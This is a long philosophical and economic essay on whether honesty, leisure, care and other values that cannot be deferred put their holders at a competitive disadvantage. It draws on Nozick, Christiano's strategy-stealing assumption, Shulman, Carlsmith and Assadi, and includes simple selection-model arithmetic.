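# Values That Cannot Be Deferred: What Moral Constraints and Process Values Cost in Competition

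## Which values can wait and which cannot

Philosophers, economists and researchers who study evolution have long been interested in competition between agents with different values. The agents may be people, firms, armies, religious communities, or computer programs that act on someone's behalf, and those who are better at gathering resources end up with more of them. An agent with scruples turns down some ways of gathering resources. If the losses add up, people who hold moral values will have less and less influence over what happens, however good the values are. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) puts it in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the worry is roughly that power wins competitions and is different from goodness, so every chance to trade some goodness for some power may be a chance to get ahead.

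This worry applies to some values much more than others. Suppose two traders with equal capital and talent compete against a third who will do anything to get rich. One of the two cares only about building hospitals with whatever money she has made by the end of her career. The other has no particular plans for his money but will not lie to get it. The hospital builder can do everything the ruthless trader does, including deceiving customers and squeezing suppliers, and differ from him only in what she buys at the end. The honest trader can copy him only until the most profitable move is a lie. Each time that happens, he has to take the next best move.

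The hospital builder can defer her value because she can serve it as well or better after she has gathered resources. Unlike the honest trader, she fits what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with other values can copy any strategy for gaining influence and gain about as much from it.

### Goals and side constraints

The distinction that separates the two traders comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A moral concern can be a goal, something to bring about as much as possible, or a side constraint, a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal. An agent with a goal G and constraints C chooses the act that best serves G from among those that do not violate C.

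A person who cares about rights can treat them as side constraints, which limit what he himself may do, or can make it a goal that as few rights as possible are violated. Nozick calls the second view a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism (the doctrine that one should bring about the greatest total happiness) but replaces maximising happiness with minimising violations. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent, and so reduce the total number of violations. A utilitarian of rights has to approve, but a person who treats rights as side constraints may not punish the man, however many violations it would prevent.

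Honesty divides in the same way, into a value that can wait and one that cannot. *Relativized Rankings* (Hammerton 2020) compares a ban on lying, which each agent must obey, with a rule that each agent must minimise lying by everyone. The ban is agent-relative because it gives Akira the aim that Akira does not lie and Mia the aim that Mia does not lie. The minimising rule is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim. In a market, someone who follows the minimising rule can lie for thirty years, grow rich, and spend the fortune on auditors and courts that prevent far more lies than she told, just as someone who wants to build hospitals can make money first. Someone who follows the ban cannot lie now to prevent lies later, so when lying is the best competitive move, she must take the next best one.

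This can make the plain ban look irrational, a difficulty philosophers call the paradox of deontology. (Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results.) Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a person who could stop two people from each injuring, lying to or killing a victim by doing the same to one other victim herself. Intuitively, she must not do it. But if such acts are so bad, why shouldn't she prefer that fewer of them happen?

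Nozick answers with cases in which a sacrifice makes sense, such as going to the dentist to avoid worse pain or saving money for old age. In these cases, the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. But a society is not a single person. When someone sacrifices one individual for others, the others gain and he gets nothing that makes up for it. Saving for old age is also the model of a deferred value, so the answer applies to the market too. The hospital builder's patience is like saving for a pension, except that the customers she cheats along the way lose money for other people's benefit.

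Philosophers dispute how far this answer extends. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), calls Nozick's discussion brilliant but faults it for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether constraints still hold in the face of catastrophe. That question also matters financially to an agent in competition, because a constraint that gives way once enough is at stake has a limit on what it can cost on any one occasion, while an absolute constraint has none.

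### Constraints, passing goods and process values

Honesty and the refusal to exploit people cannot wait because they constrain acts and apply whenever someone has a chance to lie or exploit. Some other values also cannot wait, but for different reasons.

Leisure and care for people now alive cannot be deferred, because people enjoy or miss them as time passes. Hammerton borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, a rule to spend everything available on rescuing miners who are trapped now, even if too little remains to rescue a larger number later. The rule is agent-neutral because everyone shares the aim, but the aim changes with the date. Someone who holds it cannot invest the rescue fund and come back in ten years, because these miners will be dead by then. Carlsmith lists leisure and concern for the weak among the things that extreme competition might wear away, and compares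 the effect to an intense job that allows no holiday, or only just enough.

Process values concern how something comes about, such as whether a potter throws her pots by hand or a town settles its affairs by a vote of its residents. Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in the same chapter, *Moral Constraints and the State*, is a reason to think that such values are more than a taste for certain results. The machine would give anyone the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. One of his reasons for staying out is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, though he leaves open why we want this. A process value also differs from a constraint in a way that matters commercially. The honest trader can keep his constraint by saying nothing, but the potter can only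 fulfil her value by making pots by hand, so she has to stay in business using the slower method.

Deferral is a matter of degree in all of these cases. A worker who skips his holidays at thirty can retire at fifty-five and take many of them then, but his children will have grown up and he may not live that long. An employer who underpays can later hand over the missing wages with interest, which repairs much of the harm, but he will still have exploited someone. Someone who lies today cannot undo the lie later. Whether a process value can wait depends on its exact wording. A weaver who runs power looms for twenty years and then opens a hand workshop has lost little if she wanted some handwoven cloth to exist. If she wanted her own work to be handwoven, she has lost those twenty years. Even a hospital can be deferred only by someone who does not mind which patients it treats, because people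 who fall ill before it opens get no care from it.

One argument suggests that even a ban on lying might wait. Hammerton illustrates it with a killer he names Raskolnikov, who correctly foresees that he will murder several people in the next few days unless he murders one now. If the constraint gives him the aim of not killing over his whole life, he seems to do best by killing once. If it gives him, at each moment, the aim of not killing at that moment, he must refrain. People who believe in constraints disagree about whether someone may break a constraint just to reduce their own breaches of it. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) rejects this view, while *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021) defends it.

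The choice between these views matters less for competition than one might expect. An honest trader who expects to stay honest has no later lies of his own to prevent, so neither view permits him to lie for money. The lifetime view would permit it only if he foresees that falling behind will lead him to tell worse lies later, as a firm might if it expects to falsify its accounts when the cash runs out. Firms do get into that position, but anyone who wants to lie also has a motive to believe he is in it.

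### Rewriting a constraint as a goal

A sceptic may say that the traders differ only in how we describe them, since any constraint can be rewritten as a goal. Philosophers call this rewriting "consequentialising". In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) does it by taking the considerations a theory uses to decide which acts are right and using them to rank outcomes. The resulting theory tells people to bring about the top-ranked outcome and gives the same verdicts on acts as the original. Portmore argues that this method works for any plausible theory.

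To get the same verdicts, the consequentialiser lets the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentializing* uses the case of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so if Abe's goal were simply fewer broken promises, he would have to break his. From Abe's position, however, the outcome in which he breaks his word ranks below the one in which Bert and Carl break theirs. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* offers a variant without agent-relative value, in which each agent assesses outcomes under first-personal descriptions that still use the word "my".

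The ranking must also depend on the date if it is to tell Raskolnikov to refrain. In Hammerton's formulation, an agent's killing at a time t is worse, relative to her at t, than any number of killings by others, or by herself at other times. If we replace killing with lying, the honest trader's goal on Tuesday is that he does not lie on Tuesday. He cannot meet that goal on Friday, however much money he has made by then. So he has a goal, as the sceptic wanted, but he cannot defer it any more than he could defer the constraint. The recipe is meant to preserve the constraint's verdicts, so he still refuses the same deals and loses the same ground to his rival.

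When rewriting a constraint as a goal to maximise does change something, the weights are responsible. In a 1968 paper, *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, Nozick remarked that it may always be possible to devise a "gimmicky" function whose maximisation mirrors one's moral views. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also uses the word "gimmicky" for giving one's own violations infinite negative weight. But if the weight is finite, a trader will lie when the profit is large enough to outweigh it.

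Very large weights can give implausible results when the agent is unsure what the constraint covers. In *Another thought on consequentializing deontology*, Pruss (2022) imagines someone who would not break a constraint to save a million lives. She can now save ten thousand by an act that is probably innocent, though a few morally sensitive people think a constraint forbids it. If the penalty for a breach exceeds a million lives, and she thinks there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that those people are right, the expected penalty exceeds ten thousand lives and she must let the ten thousand die. Pruss finds this very implausible. A firm that used the same arithmetic would give up large gains to avoid every practice that somebody somewhere considers shady, so it could lose more by attaching a gigantic penalty to dishonesty than by simply being honest.

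### Continuing cost, and three ways to lose

The continuing cost of a value is the competitive loss that an agent bears in every period in which it honours a value that cannot wait. Nozick's formula for pursuing a goal within constraints suggests a way to write this down. Let A be the set of acts open to an agent in some period, P the part of A that its values permit, and g(a) the growth in resources that an act a would bring. Then:

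continuing cost = (highest g(a) in A) − (highest g(a) in P)

Since P lies inside A, the cost is never negative. It is zero in any period when the most profitable act is permitted, so a continuing cost can vary from period to period. For the hospital builder, P is the same as A until the last day, so her cost is zero until then. Leisure and care enter the formula through the time and money they use up, which can't be reinvested. The formula assumes that both traders choose from the same A. If customers give a man better terms because they know he will not lie, he has options that his rival lacks and may come out ahead.

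Whether a continuing cost leads to defeat depends on what counts as defeat, and people use "outcompeted" for at least three outcomes. An agent may shrink in absolute terms, losing members or money each year until nothing remains, because its income after the cost no longer covers its upkeep. It may grow but still shrink as a share of the whole. A firm whose sales double while its market quadruples, for example, loses half its share. Or an agent may lose the power to protect itself, so that others can take what it has or dictate how it lives.

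An agent's values determine which of these should trouble it. The honest trader's constraint concerns his own acts, so he can keep it as fully with one per cent of the market as with fifty. Losing market share harms him only because he also has goals, such as providing for his children or making trade more honest. He can provide for his children with a fixed sum, whatever his market share, but reforming the whole trade probably requires a large share of it. A person who wants leisure needs enough to live on. Residents who want their town to keep deciding by vote need enough influence to stop anyone from abolishing the vote. How much they need depends on how strong their opponents have become.

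An agent that loses share also loses safety if a small holding cannot be defended against a large attacker. Some people are confident that defence will be easier than attack in the far future, even in wars between galaxies. If they are right, an agent could shrink to a tiny share and keep its values indefinitely. Carlsmith reports hearing this view often but does not rely on it. He imagines "locusts", agents that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. If a few resources are not enough to hold the locusts off, their neighbours have to keep building up arsenals, and no treaty will end the arms race because the locusts love to build weapons. By contrast, a trader in a country with working courts can be undersold by a rival for years without the rival being able to seize his shop.

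## The argument that agents can compete now and spend later

Several writers think that competition poses little threat to good values. They argue that anyone who cares about the distant future, whether she wants to build hospitals or a monument to herself, has the same motive to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers in the meantime. If all agents therefore behave alike while they compete, competition cannot favour one set of values over another. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and to an elaboration by Christiano in 2013.

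### A race to the last reachable galaxy

Shulman imagined two advanced civilisations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy and interesting lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build copies of themselves from material there and launch the copies towards the next stars. If the Locusts are even slightly faster, one might expect them to end up with nearly everything.

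Shulman replies by estimating how much slower the Eudaimonians would be. A probe of either kind needs an artificial intelligence to guide it, astronomical records and a technical library, which together might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to start producing good lives when there is nowhere further to go would add perhaps one part in a billion to that data. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass compared with its engines, fuel and machinery, so the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by 0.01 light-years, or about four days' travel at the speed of light. Uneven distances between stars and collisions with meteorites would matter far more.

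The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, so probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light-years. The race therefore ends long before a lag of a trillionth matters. Without this limit, the faster probes would eventually enclose the slower ones and take everything beyond them. Shulman also has to assume that the instruction survives billions of years of copying. Unlike animals, which mutate as they reproduce, a computer can compare redundant copies of its data and correct the errors.

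The Locusts might still gain speed through waste, for example by dismantling solar systems to give one rocket a slightly better chance of reaching the frontier. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would match them early on, because capturing more galaxies serves their purpose too. As unclaimed space runs out, waste brings less advantage, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last places they settle.

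Shulman was answering the economist Robin Hanson's work on wasteful colonisation races, and Hanson largely agreed with him. In a comment, Hanson accepted that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end with a large share of the unburned resources, provided it competed as aggressively as everyone else and used a place for its own ends only after the frontier had moved too far ahead for that place to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human being with that much patience. That is a fair point about probes, but firms and families have to rely on human beings, so Hanson's condition still applies to them.

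Shulman's tiny numbers measure the disadvantage of remembering a value until the end of the race, but not the disadvantage of acting on it along the way. If the Eudaimonians refused to build probes that suffer on the journey, or to break up inhabited planets for fuel, they would lose ground at every stop, and the calculation puts no limit on how much. If these refusals slowed them by one per cent instead of a trillionth, they would trail by 100 million light-years over the same distance. When readers raised the suffering of the probes at the time, they were told that probes would have little room for computation, so any misery on the journey would be small beside the happiness at the end. This may be correct as a sum of happiness, but it does not answer the objection that creating the suffering is wrong whatever the total.

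### Patience as the trait that wins

Christiano's 2013 essay makes the argument without appealing to space travel. He thinks natural selection favours selfishness among animals because they do not reason backwards from distant goals, so they multiply only if they directly want the things that lead to multiplying. Many people treat this as a general law of selection, mistakenly in his view, and so expect a future of cut-throat rivalry without empathy. He sees something similar in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand easily, while those that value it as a means struggle to expand without compromising what they stand for.

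Values also change as they pass from one generation to the next. Parents cannot copy their values into their children, and a long-lived foundation must hire new staff, who gradually shift its values towards those of the people available for hire. Christiano argues that if someone built agents that could plan far ahead and hand on their values intact, selection would favour the patient ones and no longer depend on what they ultimately want. Patient investors earn higher returns and come to own more of the world. People who care about the next century's government will use their influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win today's votes.

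Christiano drew a hopeful conclusion from this because he thought that people's wishes for the very long run were mostly altruistic. But his argument is discouraging for values that cannot wait. A woman who takes her holidays, looks after her father and gives money to people who are hungry this winter is spending when she could be investing. Christiano accepts that preferences about what happens to oneself will eventually die off, and that the near-term concerns that make up most of what people now want will have little influence over society. Those concerns include leisure and care for people now alive.

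Christiano's essay assumes that people with different long-run aims will pursue similar strategies for acquiring resources, and it does not discuss the honest trader, who may be as patient as anyone. One reader also pointed out that the hopeful conclusion requires people to build these far-sighted agents before much more selection has taken place, give them the altruistic values that people still hold, and make them good enough to survive against less far-sighted rivals. Christiano answered that he put the chance of managing this above 50 per cent but not at 90, mainly because everyone wants the same outcome and nobody yet sees an obstacle clearly enough to call it too hard. That is a reason not to despair, but it does not explain how people would do it.

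### Copying a rival's strategy

In 2019, Christiano stated the strategy-stealing assumption for people competing with an unaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He assumed that a group of similar size could match the system's flexible influence, which is power that its holder can decide later how to use.

The assumption comes with an argument from symmetry that Christiano took from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned system controls the rest. If the people divide into 99 groups, each as capable as the system, then each group should do at least as well as the system, and together they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that this requires a zero-sum game, in which one side's gains are the others'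 losses. In real conflicts everybody can lose, and someone who cares about avoiding that can end up at a disadvantage.

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* illustrates its argument with a small game. Player B values winning at 3 and any other outcome at 0. Player A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2, and both players losing at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. Pressing gives the presser a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both players lose. If A passes, B has the same three choices. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

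If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. If A cared only about winning, A would press and win 60% of the time. A has no moral objection to any method and no desire for leisure, but loses because A would rather let B win than risk a result that is bad for both. So even a value that can be deferred may put an agent at a disadvantage when one side can threaten disaster for everyone.

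### Where the copying stops

Christiano himself listed eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. The eleventh is that people care about things other than their long-run influence. His simplest way of handling this is to count only the part of each person's preferences that concerns the long run. Suppose 99 households and one firm each have the same amount of money. If the firm puts all of its money towards future influence and each household puts in a tenth, the households together put in 9.9 times as much as the firm, and the firm starts with about 9 per cent of the total instead of 1 per cent. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that does not change the dynamics of strategy stealing.

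The firm's advantage is one-time only if a household can divide its fortune once, into a fund to live on and a fund to invest, and the second fund can then grow as fast as the firm's. Some values allow this. A couple who value free time could set aside enough for a modest life with plenty of it and invest the rest purely for profit. (Critics object that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value.) But honesty can't be confined to the first fund. An honest investor must also earn honestly on the second fund for as long as he invests.

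Christiano notes that people may have preferences about how they acquire resources, and that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead of them. If the preferences are strong, the assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to suppress the unscrupulous. He still guesses that the effect would be small, because he expects most short-term preferences to be compatible with defending oneself and gathering resources. He says he is not confident in this guess, and he gives no measurements to support it. The guess is plausible for a shopkeeper whose customers would soon catch him lying, but much less so for a business that depends on deceiving strangers once.

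In the discussion of the essay, critics noticed that people were using the same name for two claims. The first is that one can match a rival's flexible influence, and the second is that this kind of influence is enough to secure a good outcome. The honest trader has trouble with the second claim as well as the first, because money made by lying could not restore what he gave up by lying.

Carlsmith's talk connects the problem to what AI developers call the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to get a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Part of the tax is technical. It is easier to train a system to maximise clicks than to do good, because a computer can count clicks but cannot measure good. Carlsmith asks what would remain if engineers removed the technical part, so that anyone could give a system any goal without extra resources. He answers that some goals would still put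 those who hold them at a disadvantage because of their content. A trading program that perfectly carried out the honest trader's wishes would turn down the same deals that he does.

Constraints are only one way the content of an agent's values can put it at a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith also considers that the most competitive strategy may involve a great deal of suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A utilitarian has no rule against any of these, but unlike an indifferent rival, she counts the suffering as a loss. She will adopt that strategy only when she expects to do enough good later to outweigh the harm.

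When an audience member asked whether failures of strategy stealing favour bad values, Carlsmith conceded that his framing was a little unfair. He could choose, from all possible value systems, the one that would beat the good ones. Bad agents can have constraints too (a criminal clan may forbid its members to inform on each other, whatever the reward), and then both sides are at a disadvantage. His examples show that a rival could have an advantage over scrupulous people, but not that such a rival will appear or how large its advantage would be.

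### Why agreement does not remove the cost

Carlsmith thinks writers on this subject too often conflate two problems. The first is competition that is merely wasteful. In an arms race, for example, each country builds weapons because the other does, and both would be better off with smaller arsenals. Everyone has a reason to sign an agreement that ends such competition, provided it can be enforced, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make these agreements easier. The second problem is a rival who gains from the contest and so has no such reason to sign, with the locusts as the extreme case.

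An honest firm is in a poor position to bargain for a ban on lying. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both are honest and 8 if both lie, because customers become wary. If only one lies, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. Two unscrupulous firms would both lie, so both would accept an enforceable ban that raised their earnings from 8 to 10. But if one firm is honest on principle, its unscrupulous rival earns 14 and would refuse a ban that cut its earnings to 10.

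The honest firm could pay its rival to accept the ban, which is worth 5 to the honest firm and costs the rival 4. If it pays 4.5, the honest firm ends up with 5.5 and its rival with 14.5. The deal raises total earnings from 19 to 20 by removing the waste, but the gap between the firms is as wide as before. An unscrupulous firm can get the ban without paying because it can threaten to lie too, a threat the honest firm cannot make.

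### Restricting the competition

When agreement fails, people can still restrict the competition by force. Christiano's remark about suppressing the unscrupulous amounts to this. Laws against fraud already do it in ordinary markets. They apply to fraudsters without their consent, and they reduce the honest trader's continuing cost by making lies less profitable. One questioner told Carlsmith that his conclusion sounded much like the targeted limits liberal democracies have put on capitalism. Carlsmith remarked that the true answer is sometimes boring, and did not dispute the comparison.

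Restriction does not always require a state. Assadi uses the political economist Elinor Ostrom's example of the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, who were in danger of overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers watched each other and enforced the rules themselves. But they all depended on the same fish, so overfishing would have hurt them all. It is less clear that such a scheme would hold against someone who gained from breaking it up.

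The remedy becomes alarming when the rivals do not exist yet or could come from anywhere. Carlsmith suggests it might require a ban on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technical progress or military power. He compares this to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Whoever enforced the limits would need extraordinary foresight, and would also have to control rivalry among their own subordinates. The result might be totalitarian rule. It might also be stagnation, as when guilds and monopolies keep out newcomers who would do better.

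A civilisation that had restrained itself could also be defenceless against an alien one that had not, though Carlsmith suspects no aliens are close enough to matter. Despite these risks, he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restriction, at least on locust-like values. He does not claim to know how to weigh the dangers of control against the dangers of competition in a particular case.

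Assadi looks at what happens if nobody imposes limits, and uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical example is the spread of farming. Farming societies got more food from the same land and so supported more people, and they tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Foragers could not defer their way of life, because a band that farmed for a few centuries to grow strong would no longer have been a band of foragers.

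Three conditions could in principle prevent such an outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or an advantage of defence over attack so strong that a group can ignore its competitors. Assadi turns these into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

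Assuming humanity does not die out first, someone who gives each condition an even chance, given that the ones before it have failed, must put the probability at one in eight or more. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate, but aims to show how many confident beliefs a person needs to dismiss the possibility.

The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it difficult to see how else it could be prevented, but also mentions evidence that casts doubt on this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some cost to their economies, and constitutions and religions have features that last for centuries but do not look like competitive advantages. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. People are now far richer than survival requires, and technology changes so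 quickly that selection has no time to settle on the best institutions for any one stage. Once growth and invention slow down, the pressure may return. This explanation is reasonable, but another is that the pressure on institutions was never very strong.

Defence can protect an uncompetitive way of life, whether or not people put off living by it. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life without having to compete with farmers. People who defer instead compete hard now and live by their values once they are safe. Assadi doubts that people would be willing to give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future. Deferral is also harder for honest people, because competing as hard as their rivals may require them to lie.

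### The cost of keeping a value while waiting

Even the hospital builder may have to use some resources before the last day to make sure that her future self, her managers and her heirs will still want hospitals. People who expect values and competition to remain coupled, so that competition keeps shaping what agents want, base their case on this burden. An agent that insists on loyal successors must proceed carefully, while one that is content for any successor to hold power can expand quickly and experiment with new kinds of successor without checking them.

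The coupling argument draws on familiar behaviour. Some people give money away while young because they fear they will lose the wish to, and some devout people avoid learning things that might unsettle their faith. Colonies have often broken away from the countries that founded them, yet some of those countries had more influence on the world than they would have had without colonies. But an agent whose successors are nothing like it has not really passed anything on. The argument therefore implies that selection will favour moderate loyalty, and less of it at frontiers, where moving quickly secures unclaimed resources and unfamiliar conditions make successors hard to check.

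Shulman's error-correcting codes are only a partial answer. They can keep an instruction unchanged for billions of years, but they cannot guarantee that a redesigned, much more capable successor will interpret it as its author did. Assadi lists stronger safeguards that an advanced AI might have, since it need not age or die and people could reset it to an earlier state if its goals began to drift. Advocates of coupling reply that present AI systems are so disorderly that leaving one component alone would not be enough to preserve their values.

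They also observe that the most powerful societies today are not those that police their members' opinions most strictly, which suggests that too much stability is a handicap. But authoritarian states differ from open ones in many other ways, and censoring citizens is not the same as choosing successors. No one in this debate has measured the competitive disadvantage of checking a successor. The claim is only that competition has at least a 30 per cent chance of continuing to shape values indefinitely.

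If the coupling argument is right, the hospital builder's lead over the honest trader is smaller than it seemed. It may even be easier to pass on a constraint than a distant goal. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* notes, as one such failure, that people can more easily build institutions to pursue goals that are easy to check. Auditors can check each year whether the trader's heir has lied, but they cannot check whether the builder's heir has kept to the goal until the money is spent. Unfortunately, this also favours a rival who wants only profit, which is easier to check than honesty.

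### Values that competition might produce

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested that many good values came from competition, whereas the arguments so far treat it as something those values must survive. He began with plankton, which compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water but have not collapsed into a single, perfect species. As one type spreads, others gain by specialising against it, a process biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge acknowledged that plankton have no values, so the example shows only that harsh competition need not make everything alike.

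Millidge's case for values starts from cooperation. A group that works together can overpower individuals who do not, so competition favours the dispositions that hold groups together. Affection and friendship help people find partners, and anger at cheats leads people to punish those who take without giving. People do not have time to work out on each occasion what is likely to happen to them if they steal, so they rely on rules such as the ban on theft. Millidge expects that a large population of competing AI systems might develop similar values, and he thinks liberal societies out-competed most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries for the same reason. Carlsmith is wary of such evidence because a century or so of success covers only a small sample of the possible political arrangements.

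Millidge's argument depends on several conditions. Agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must be able to gain from trade, communicate, and remember who has cheated. They must also be unable to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them. He admits that advanced AI systems might not meet these conditions. Agents that could do this calculation every time might still cooperate, but they would keep looking for the best moment to defect. They would have no values in the sense that moral philosophers give the word, and so no constraint against lying.

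Carlsmith considers a related hope that even a world of locusts would contain some of what we care about. Locusts have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and any mind that can model itself may be conscious. He thinks the question of consciousness is open, but he is more doubtful about pleasure. He is also more doubtful about kindness, since people who are nice to useful partners are often not nice to the weak.

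His doubt about kindness also applies to Millidge's argument. Competition can reward honesty towards customers who would find out they had been cheated and go elsewhere, but honesty with them already costs the trader little or nothing in the long run. The honest trader must also be honest with the tourist who will never come back and the widow who will never read the contract. Neither can punish him, so Millidge's mechanism gives him no reason to deal honestly with them unless word gets around. The mechanism also gives no one a reason to value a potter's handwork or an afternoon off, unless these make people better partners.

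## Selection models: how large a continuing cost must be to matter

If some honest acts cost the trader money that he never recovers, he will grow more slowly than a rival who lies. How much this matters depends on the difference in their growth rates and how long they compete.

### The growth gap

Let rivals grow at a rate g and let people who hold a costly value grow at g − c, where c is their continuing cost. The growth gap between the two groups is then c. After t years of continuous growth, the rivals' resources have multiplied by exp(gt) and the holders' by exp((g − c)t), so

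holders ÷ rivals = starting ratio × exp(−ct)

The common growth rate g has dropped out, so a boom that lifts everyone equally does nothing for the holders' relative position. The ratio halves every ln 2 ÷ c years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. If holders start with 90 per cent of all resources, the formula gives these results:

| Continuing cost per year | Ratio halves every | Holders' share after 100 years | Holders' share after 500 years |
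|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 84.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 69 years | 76.8% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.7% | practically nothing |

In the second row, holders begin with nine times as much as their rivals. A century at a cost of 0.5 per cent a year multiplies that ratio by exp(−0.5), or 0.607, which reduces it to about 5.46 and leaves holders with a share of 84.5 per cent. They keep their majority for about 440 years. If g is 2 per cent, their resources multiply by 4.5 in the first century, while their rivals' multiply by 7.4.

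The decline is hard to see at first. When holders have a share s of the total and bear a continuing cost c, their share falls by c × s × (1 − s) per year. If the cost is 0.5 per cent, a 90 per cent share falls by less than a twentieth of a percentage point per year. The yearly loss rises to an eighth of a point when the two sides are equal.

The cost can vary from year to year, because the formula includes only its sum over time. A trader who is tempted to lie one year in ten, and gives up 5 per cent of growth that year by refusing, falls behind as fast as one who gives up 0.5 per cent every year.

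### One-off losses and losses of reinvestment

A one-off loss of resources, such as the fund that Christiano's households set aside to live on, lowers the ratio only once. If holders lose a tenth of what they own and then grow as fast as everyone else, the ratio drops to 0.9 of its starting value and stays there. A continuing cost of 0.5 per cent a year lowers the ratio by the same amount in 21 years and keeps lowering it after that.

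Many continuing costs come out of reinvestment. Consider a family firm that gives away a tenth of its profits each year and ploughs back the rest, while its rivals plough back everything. In general, if holders lose a fraction f of reinvestment, they grow at (1 − f)g, so c equals fg. By the time rivals have grown by a factor G, holders have grown by G to the power 1 − f, and the ratio of holders to rivals has fallen by

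G to the power −f

If f is 10 per cent and G is a million, the ratio falls to about a quarter of its starting value, and holders who began with 90 per cent still have 69 per cent. If G is 10^30, roughly the growth from one kilogram to the mass of the Sun, the ratio falls to a thousandth of its starting value and the holders' share falls to 0.9 per cent.

The loss in this formula depends on how much growth is still to come, not on how long that growth takes. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year needs about 690 years to grow a million-fold, and one that grows by 20 per cent needs about 69, but the family firm falls behind by the same proportion in both. Holders who want to keep at least half of their starting ratio can lose 5 per cent of reinvestment over a million-fold expansion, but only 1 per cent over an expansion of 10 to the 30th. Shulman points out that probes can reach only so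 many galaxies, which limits G, though the limit is very high.

### Which investors survive

Economists have long asked a version of this question about which investors end up owning the market. An old argument, often credited to Milton Friedman, holds that markets favour traders with accurate information, whose views then come to set prices. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed mathematically that when markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every possible event, a trader's long-run fate depends on her discount factor as well as her beliefs. The discount factor is the weight she gives to consumption next period relative to consumption now, and it is higher for more patient traders.

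A companion paper builds on results that the pair published in 1992 and contains a worked example. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, imagine a world that is in state A or state B each period, with one asset that pays only in A and another that pays only in B. A trader with discount factor β spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each period and invests the rest, split between the assets according to how likely she thinks each state is. The general result for such markets uses a survival index:

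survival index = log β − belief error

The belief error is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's own, which measures how far apart they are and is zero only when they agree. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning her consumption tends to zero.

If two traders have the same beliefs, the gap between their indices is the difference in their patience, and this gap plays the role of c. A trader who spends 4 per cent of her wealth each year, because she takes long holidays and looks after her father, has a discount factor of 0.96. Her wealth halves about every 67 years relative to that of a rival who spends 3 per cent.

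Patience can also make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and a trader with a discount factor of 0.98 wrongly believes that A has a 60 per cent chance. Her belief error is 0.020 and her index is −0.041. A trader who knows the true odds but has a discount factor of 0.95 has a lower index, −0.051, so the better-informed trader vanishes and prices come to reflect the wrong odds.

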